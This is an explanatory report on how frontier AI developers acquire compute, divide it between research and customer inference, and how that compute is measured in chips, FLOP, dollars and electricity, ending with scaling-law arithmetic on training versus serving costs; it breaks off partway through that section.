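# Forecasting how frontier AI developers use their compute under competition, and the electricity it will take

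## What AI compute is and how it is measured

Compute is the AI industry's word for the computing power used to develop and run AI models. The frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general models, now need so much of it that OpenAI reports its own in gigawatts, the unit engineers use for power stations. Each company has to decide how much compute to buy, and then how to divide it between working on its next model and serving users of its current one. Both decisions affect how fast AI improves and how much electricity the grid must deliver, and each company makes them while watching what its rivals decide.

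AI developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so most public figures are researchers' estimates based on company filings, press reports and data on power supply. One of the main sources is *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.

### Chips, data centres and who controls them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training and running a model mostly involve multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, which ordinary processors do far too slowly. Nvidia leads the market with its GPUs, or graphics processing units, which descend from graphics chips. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of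 them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

A data centre is the building or campus that houses the chips and the servers, network, cooling equipment and grid connection they need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site will need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle, more land than 450 soccer fields, and $32 billion.

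Companies that run AI models often do not own the chips they use. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave own data centres and sell access to them, often under contracts of several years. "Renting" cloud capacity is a clearer term than the industry's "buying", because the customer owns no hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, while *AI Chip Users* estimates who has them available to use, so a chip that OpenAI rents counts as OpenAI's even while it sits idle. Ownership and use can differ a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic use far more compute than they own, while Google owns far more than its AI laboratory uses, because it rents some out and needs more for its other products.

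Five US-based developers probably had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has relied mainly on Amazon and Google and now also rents from Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' computing capacity, though Meta has also signed large cloud contracts. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, trains its Grok models at SpaceX's Colossus sites near Memphis. SpaceX also rents part of that capacity to Anthropic, which has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Several of these suppliers therefore compete with their customers. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize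 their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Partly to escape that dependence, Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, which is somewhere between renting and owning. Partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute inside them for five years, at a total rent of $125.2 billion.

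It is also unclear whose compute to count when cloud companies run a developer's models for their own customers. Microsoft, for instance, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) includes this compute in its estimate for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it, but not in its estimate for OpenAI, which does not. Including or excluding it could change either estimate by 10 to 25%.

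### What developers do with compute

Researchers start work on a model by running many experiments at various scales to learn which ideas hold up before they commit to a big run. They also use existing models to generate synthetic data, such as text, code or worked solutions, for the next model to learn from. The new model then goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. Post-training turns the result into something people can use, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

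Inference is running a trained model. Customer inference answers requests from the public and businesses. Internal inference serves the developer's own staff and research, such as when an engineer uses a model to write code.

A released model's final training run consists of its pre-training and post-training. Research compute is a much broader category that includes running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released.

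Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, object to the popular division of AI compute into training and inference because the final training run is only the last step of a long search. At all three companies they examined, that run took less than half of R&D compute spending. The final run therefore costs far less than developing the model, and a competitor that learns which ideas worked might repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

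The inference category is also imprecise, because developers run inference for their own work as well as for customers. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which is technically inference, and generating synthetic data is entirely inference. When a developer's own engineers use a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks with little supervision, it does the same kind of calculation as it does for customers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

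Compute can be divided by purpose or by type of calculation. An economist would divide it by purpose, separating research, which is an investment in future models, from customer inference, which brings in revenue today. An engineer studying how heavily the chips are used would divide it by type of calculation, and would count much of "training" as inference. Company accounts do not resolve the ambiguity. OpenAI's reported spending for 2024 listed training and research separately, but outsiders do not know how the company distinguished them, so Epoch AI had to combine the two into a single research-and-development total.

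### Three measures that disagree

The three common measures of AI compute are the computing power of the chips, the cost, and the amount of arithmetic the chips actually perform. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic is the main user, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion.

H100-equivalents (H100e) measure the combined computing power of a fleet that contains different kinds of chips. Each chip counts as its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI models tolerate well, divided by the peak speed of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Counting chips alone would miss these differences in speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 65%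 more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the mix had shifted to faster models.

At the end of 2025 the five developers stood roughly as follows, by Epoch AI's estimates.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
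| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. The world total depends on whether one counts all chips sold or only those running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates cumulative sales of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Of these, about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two.

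H100e is based on a chip's peak speed, so it can overstate how much the chip gets done in practice. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as one full H100e because it has the same peak speed, but it gets less done in real training because it moves data more slowly to and from memory and between chips.

FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is the measure of work done. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second describes a chip's speed, as kilometres per hour describe a car's, and total FLOP describes the distance covered. The largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu use this formula:

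cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. It is low and varies by job. Denain and Wu assume roughly 15 to 35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, because generating text leaves more of the chip's arithmetic units idle. Suppose a pre-training run and a reinforcement-learning run each take 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that have a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost $2 an hour. At 25% utilisation, the pre-training run needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. At 10%, the reinforcement-learning run needs 28 million chip-hours and costs $56 million. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for half of the FLOP but 71% of the spending. Experiments also take a larger share of spending than of FLOP, because failed jobs, debugging and gaps between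 runs cost money but add little arithmetic.

The third measure, spending in dollars, can be counted in several ways. A cloud company that builds a data centre records capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A developer that rents the same chips records a running cost, so adding the two together counts the hardware twice. The figures can also differ greatly for a single company. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet started came to about $321.4 billion. Forlini reports that Anthropic's actual bill for compute was $5.6 billion in the second quarter.

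A dollar also buys different amounts of compute for different developers. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI guesses that an H100e-hour costs Google less than $1, compared with $1.20 to $1.50 for the cloud capacity Meta rented in 2025.

All of this matters when someone asks a simple question, such as how much compute Anthropic had in 2025 compared with OpenAI.

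| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending, whole of 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| H100e, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |

Some of the gap is probably due to timing. The spending covers a full year and the other rows describe its last day, so a company that grew mostly in the autumn would look small in the first row and large in the others. Anthropic's heavy use of Amazon and Google chips may also have made its compute cheaper. The Amazon chips deliver less computing power per watt than Nvidia's newest, which would explain why Anthropic's share is a little lower in H100e than in gigawatts. The 1.4 GW figure may also be inaccurate, since it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors about a competitor.

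### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and the forecasting chain

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about the same as a countertop microwave. At 1,000 watts, it would use 0.05 kilowatt-hours in three minutes and 8,760 in a year of continuous running. A million chips at that power would draw one gigawatt (GW) and use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A utility needs to know the gigawatts to size a data centre's connection and the terawatt-hours to plan how much electricity to generate. Data centres typically average 60 to 80% of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI.

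A forecast of frontier AI's electricity needs has to answer five questions in turn. OpenAI is a useful example because it is the only one of the five developers to have published its power capacity over several years.

1. How much compute will the developer have? OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before.
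2. How will the developer divide it? Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split between research and inference in 2025. Rivalry acts most directly on this question and the one before it.
3. How much power will the chips draw? OpenAI's figure was 1.9 GW, which most likely covers the computing equipment alone.
4. For how many hours, and how close to full load? A constant 1.9 GW for a year would be 16.6 TWh, before adding anything for cooling or subtracting anything for idle time.
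5. On which grid? OpenAI's capacity is spread over sites belonging to several cloud companies, so no single utility faces all of it. New Carlisle's 1.1 GW, by contrast, lands on one spot in Indiana.

Researchers often have to work backward from power to chips. The estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI was converted from the 1.9 GW, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. Converting it back into gigawatts would only recover the original number. An estimate from a separate source is more informative, and Epoch AI made one from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. For the end of 2025 it gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 the two methods give 506,000 and 384,000, so even for the developer that has disclosed the most, the starting point for measuring growth is uncertain by about a third.

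## How frontier developers divide their compute now

A frontier developer can use the same chips for research or to serve customers, and the five largest developers rarely disclose how they divide their chips between the two. Researchers have estimated the split for OpenAI and Anthropic from leaked documents, press reports and profit margins. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, had to report their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have released too little information for a comparable estimate.

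*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025. Epoch AI published the analysis and produced the other figures below.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Research as share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |
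| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The inference column should contain only the cost of serving customers, but OpenAI's own figures raise doubts about that.

### OpenAI

The 2024 estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes projections for the final quarter. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was an accounting charge that spread a larger bill over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the bill $2 billion and the total for training and research $5 billion.

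That assumption has little effect on the split. OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 would be $6 billion if it had spread the bill over three years, or $4 billion if we take the charge at face value. Research would get between 69 and 77% of compute spending in any of these cases. The assumption has a larger effect on growth. If research compute spending was $5 billion in 2024, it rose by two-thirds to reach $8.3 billion in 2025. Yet Sevilla and colleagues use a growth rate of 2.3 times a year for OpenAI's research spending and call it comparable to the growth in research compute. That rate would require a 2024 figure of about $3.6 billion.

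The inference figure for 2024 is probably too low. Sevilla and colleagues cite a later press report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting together. In OpenAI's audited accounts, the cost of revenue (the direct cost of what a company sells) was $2.65 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. Zitron published these figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*.

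Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's 2025 inference spending from its profit margin. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and reportedly kept 33% of it after paying for inference, which implies that inference cost about $8.8 billion. OpenAI had aimed for a margin of 46%, according to The Decoder. At that margin, inference would have cost about $7.1 billion on the same revenue.

Almost half of OpenAI's inference spending went on serving users who pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that the company spent around $4.5 billion on serving paying users, which leaves about $4 billion for free users. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers. A company can record the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did so in the first half of 2025, when its reported sales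 and marketing costs were far higher than its earlier spending would suggest. If so, its cost of revenue for that period leaves out a large part of its inference spending.

The audited accounts also break down what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. Of $17.2 billion in 2025, $10.59 billion was for research and development, $6.05 billion counted as cost of revenue, and nearly all the rest was for sales and marketing. Research and development thus made up 62% of these payments, compared with the even split that Sevilla and colleagues arrived at. This is an imperfect measure of how OpenAI divides its compute, because the payments leave out Oracle, CoreWeave and other suppliers, and may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20% or about $2.6 billion, which is not spending on compute. Removing that sum would raise the research share, while adding the cost of serving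 free users from other clouds would lower it.

A different leak seems to contradict all of this. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reported that OpenAI spent $3.76 billion on inference at Microsoft in 2024, about twice the figure usually cited, and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. But OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for everything other than research and development totaled only $6.6 billion in all of 2025. If both leaks are accurate, the research budget must have included at least $2 billion of inference. If fourth-quarter inference spending only matched the third quarter's, that amount rises to $5.7 billion, more than half of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research.

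The discrepancy may arise because an accountant would reasonably charge the inference used in reinforcement learning and synthetic data to research. One set of documents may also be wrong or use different prices, and Zitron could not reconcile the inference figures with earlier reports. The first explanation is at least consistent with both years, since the Azure figure also exceeded the audited cost of revenue in 2024.

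OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to compute for 2026, but no breakdown of that total is available. The latest estimate is therefore the even split of 2025. Research had a much larger share in 2024, so a forecaster cannot safely assume that the split stayed the same in 2026.

### Anthropic

The 2025 estimate for Anthropic comes from projections reported by The Information in December 2025. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models, all of which Epoch AI counts as research compute. It also expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies $2.7 billion in spending on inference. Epoch AI calls the result "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports rarely specify which costs each category includes.

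The $6.8 billion total for Anthropic's 2025 compute spending still looks plausible. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the IPO prospectus, gives actual 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year. Anthropic would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the total, and it spent $3.4 billion in the quarter after that. These figures don't confirm how much went to research.

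Anthropic's prospectus has made its total spending in 2026 much clearer. The first-quarter figures below come from subtracting the second-quarter expense from the half-year expense of $8.945 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
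|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

At the third-quarter rate Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

The compute expense used for the revenue-to-compute ratio in the last column includes research, as Sacra points out, so the ratio doesn't measure how profitably Anthropic serves its customers. If Anthropic doubled its research compute, the ratio would fall even if the cost of serving customers stayed the same.

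The fall in the third quarter doesn't mean that Anthropic shifted compute towards research either. The company blamed its lower operating margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, for which it paid higher prices. It also estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without the cuts, the ratio would have been about 1.78.

Comparisons with other companies also need a correction for how each one records sales made through cloud companies. Anthropic sells some of its models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records everything the customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. A developer that recorded only its own share as revenue would have a lower ratio for the same compute.

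Anthropic amended its prospectus twice in November 2026, the second time with *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Forlini, writing about the original filing, and Sacra, writing about the first amendment, both report compute as a single expense, without dividing it between research and serving customers.

Revenue and compute spending can still rule out some divisions. If Anthropic had kept the 40% gross margin it projected for 2025, serving customers would have cost 60% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $19.9 billion. Its entire compute bill for those months was $18.8 billion. The cost of serving customers must therefore have fallen below 60% of revenue, even if Anthropic did no research.

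The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to inference can be estimated from its margin. Palazzolo wrote *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* just after the company published the prospectus. If 85% is the margin on serving all customers and applies to the full nine months, inference cost about $5 billion, or 27% of compute spending. At a 60% margin, it would have cost $13.3 billion, or 71%. The 85% figure may leave out free users or cover only some products, so Anthropic could have been spending most of its compute on research or most of it on customers.

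### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

At Google and Meta, outsiders would have to separate the AI laboratory's compute from the rest of the company's before they could estimate how much goes to research and how much to inference. Both companies also use AI chips to run recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and advertisements each user sees. Google also rents chips to cloud customers.

Google owned roughly five million H100e at the end of 2025 and has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes running Google DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, while the other half includes recommender systems and other internal work outside DeepMind. Epoch AI points out that DeepMind's models account for more than half of Google's compute only if Gemini's use within Google Cloud is larger than the non-frontier work outside it. For example, if Gemini's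 use within Google Cloud were 10% of Google's total and the non-frontier work were 20%, DeepMind's research and models would account for 10% within Google Cloud and 30% outside it, or 40% altogether. Epoch AI guesses that the actual share is slightly under half, but Google has not disclosed how much compute goes to Gemini within Google Cloud or to non-frontier work outside it.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 it split its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems. Meta then reorganised around frontier AI and began renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the estimate was soon out of date. The two categories also overlap, because Meta's recommender systems are large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and research on one can carry over to the other.

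By contrast, outsiders know a good deal about SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis, which had around 550,000 H100e of capacity at the end of 2025. But capacity doesn't show how much of that compute trained Grok and how much answered users. SpaceX has since rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so the sites' capacity is no longer a good guide even to how much compute SpaceXAI uses in total.

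### How much goes to final training runs

Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in 2024, or 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and basic research. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of any run, so Epoch AI estimated each one.

Most of the $500 million was probably for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and other evidence to estimate that the model's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so if the errors in chip count, duration and price are independent,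 there is an 80% chance that the cost was between roughly $205 million and $750 million. Even the upper figure is only 15% of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

For the other models Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted it into dollars. GPT-4o is a convenient example, because Epoch AI put its training at between 1×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵ FLOP. With the middle of that range, and with the peak speed and mid-range utilisation and price that Denain and Wu use for pre-training, the calculation is:

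2.2×10²⁵ ÷ (9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.23 × 3,600) ≈ 27 million chip-hours

27 million chip-hours × $2.12 ≈ $57 million

The 80% range around this figure is about $22 million to $150 million, a sevenfold difference. The FLOP estimate contributes the most to this range, varying by a factor of five, while utilisation and price each vary by a factor of about two. If a developer published the FLOP of its training runs, that alone would remove most of the uncertainty.

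Denain and Wu applied the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai, whose listing documents give research compute spending directly. They matched each year's spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter into that year, because a company pays for a model's development before releasing it.

| Developer | Year of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
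| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| MiniMax without its Hailuo video models | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 12.2% |

Denain and Wu state a range for only the last of these shares, MiniMax without Hailuo. Their 90% range is 6.4 to 23.5%, almost a factor of four. They ran 50,000 simulations, varying price and utilisation between simulations but using the same values for every model within each one. This is sensible because all the models were trained in the same market, but it means that errors on one model do not cancel errors on another.

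The utilisation assumed for reinforcement learning is especially worrying because Denain and Wu give it as 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. Using the middle of the lower range instead of the middle of the higher one would roughly triple the estimated cost of a reinforcement-learning run.

The disclosed spending figures are also uncertain. Z.ai's figure covers only compute bought from outside suppliers, not hardware it owns or leases, so its research total is higher and the share spent on final runs is probably lower. For MiniMax, Epoch AI has published both $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025 and $142 million for just the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right, a full year of research cost more than Denain and Wu assumed, and MiniMax's 22.6% share is too high.

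### Do followers explore less than leaders?

A developer at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, and most do not. A developer further behind can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers, or learn from a successful product that something is possible. It should therefore need fewer experiments and be able to put more of its research compute into final runs. If followers can skip most of the exploration, a leader's spending also benefits its rivals.

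MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share of compute on final runs more than twice OpenAI's. Training on Claude's outputs could explain this, as Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for that purpose. Z.ai's share of 12.3% is too close to OpenAI's 9.6% to support the prediction, given the errors in both figures.

The case for MiniMax also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu estimate that one of them, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, and it looks much like the other two. Denain and Wu describe this figure as a lower bound because it removes Hailuo's training runs but leaves Hailuo's experiments in the research total. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used 32.7% of the research compute, the share for the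 remaining models would be about 18%, which does not clearly show whether MiniMax resembles OpenAI.

There are other reasons to doubt the comparison. The OpenAI figure is for 2024, when one very large run made up most of the numerator, while the Chinese figures run well into 2025. A run also counts as final only if the company releases the model, so a developer that releases nearly everything it trains will have a higher share than one that keeps large models to itself, even if the two do identical research.

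Copying might not raise the share, because training on a stronger model's answers can reduce the compute needed for the final run as well as for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that this may let a follower get close to the frontier with several times less compute. If final runs and experiments shrank in proportion, the share would stay the same even though the follower used much less compute.

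*Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes more modestly from the same data that MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more compute on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they learn from the leaders, they still need to explore. That seems right, and it holds under every adjustment above. Supporting the stronger claim, that followers explore proportionately less, would require data on several more companies over the same year. Tracking one company as it caught up or fell behind would help even more.

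### How the choice of measure changes the split

These are all shares of spending. Final training runs would make up a larger share of FLOP, because experiments keep the chips less busy. If final runs took 10% of the money and achieved twice the utilisation of other research, they would account for 18% of the FLOP. The training FLOP that a developer reports to a regulator is therefore a poor guide to its research spending, and vice versa.

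Spending also depends on the prices each developer pays. For example, if Anthropic used its expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to serve customers, inference would take a larger share of its spending than of its chips. Inference would take a smaller share of spending than of chips if that compute went mainly to research.

Compute on other companies' clouds can change the split more than either of these. OpenAI's bill excludes the inference that Microsoft runs for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting it would raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. Because nearly all of the addition would be inference, research's share of estimated 2025 spending would fall from 49% to 39%, or to 32% at the upper limit. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an addition of roughly 25% for Anthropic too, which would reduce research from 60% to 48%.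 The *AI Chip Users Documentation*, however, treats Anthropic as already paying for this compute, in which case research would stay at 60%.

The same problem affects Z.ai, whose 95% share for research looks extraordinarily high. Z.ai publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The 95% is a share of Z.ai's own spending, so it leaves out inference that others pay for. Others may well use far more compute running Z.ai's models than Z.ai does.

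### Is inference now most AI compute?

Estimates for 2025 put serving customers at about half of OpenAI's compute spending and 40% of Anthropic's. Including the compute that other companies' clouds use to run their models would raise OpenAI's share to about 61%, and Anthropic's to about 52% if its own bill excludes that compute. If "inference" means serving customers, these estimates do not clearly support the common industry claim that inference now uses most AI compute, at least for frontier developers.

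The claim is better supported if it refers to the type of calculation rather than its purpose. Zitron's figures imply that OpenAI spent at least $12.3 billion on inference at Microsoft in 2025, or 72% of everything it paid Microsoft, assuming again that the fourth quarter matched the third. The audited accounts, which record spending by purpose, list 62% of the same payments as research. Both figures can be correct if much of the research spending went on inference.

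The claim that inference uses most AI compute is plausible for the industry as a whole, but nobody seems to have measured it. The five largest developers probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 40% and used half of it to serve customers, inference would be the majority worldwide as long as it used more than half of the remaining 60%. That remainder includes a lot of inference, from recommender systems serving billions of people and open-weight models running for businesses. But it also includes smaller developers training models, and if they resemble MiniMax and Z.ai, they use most of their compute for research.

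## How a developer would choose between training and inference

Even a developer with no rivals would have to decide how much compute to spend on training a model and how much on running it. The two partly substitute for each other: a developer can train a small model for longer so that serving it takes less compute, or train less and have the model work longer on each answer. If the rate of exchange between them is steady, it determines how the developer should split its compute budget, and under the simplest assumptions an even split is best. The reasoning is easier to follow without rivals, who complicate it mainly by shortening the time in which a developer can earn money from a model.

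### The arithmetic of training and serving

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store what they have learned in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much arithmetic training and running a model take. Processing a token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about 4N FLOP per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, while serving one token takes about 2N.

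It follows that a model of any size has used as much compute in service as in training once it has served 3D tokens. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

training: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9×10²³ FLOP

serving: 2 × 70 billion = 1.4×10¹¹ FLOP per token

break-even: 5.9×10²³ ÷ 1.4×10¹¹ ≈ 4.2 trillion tokens

A popular model can reach 3D quickly. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. Developers were then training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, so a single model carrying all that traffic would have reached 3D, or 30 trillion tokens, in 300 days, and sooner if we also count the tokens in users' prompts.

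Measured in money, the break-even point comes even earlier, because utilisation is lower for generating text than for training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, assume 50% utilisation for training and 1% for generation. Each FLOP of generation then costs 50 times as much on the same chip, and Chinchilla would break even after generating 84 billion tokens. But 1% is about as low as utilisation gets. At 25% for training and 10% for generation, the figures used earlier for pre-training and reinforcement learning, Chinchilla would break even after 1.7 trillion tokens.

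The approximations also leave out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the missing compute per token is 2N multiplied by the length of the text in tokens and divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For a model with a width of 8,192, this would add about 1% to 2N for a text of 1,024 tokens, the length they mostly used, and would roughly double it for a text of 100,000 tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes attention in inference compute, for both the prompt and the output.

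Some newer models don't use every parameter for every token. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which part of the network runs only once per chunk of text, so its developers counted the FLOP per token directly instead of using 6N. The 3D rule should still hold, since training on a token still takes about three times as much arithmetic as serving one.

### Why heavy use favours smaller models

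In 2020 the standard advice was to use extra compute mostly to make models larger. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice, building very large models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice by training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results to a formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

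L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little data. To minimise L for a given amount of training compute, 6ND, a developer should increase N and D in roughly equal proportions as compute grows, or about 20 tokens per parameter. As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

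Chinchilla also takes a quarter as much compute to serve. Hoffmann and colleagues noted this benefit but optimised for training compute alone. Sardana and colleagues instead asked which combination of N and D minimises the total compute for training and serving at a given loss.

total FLOP = 6ND + 2N × tokens served

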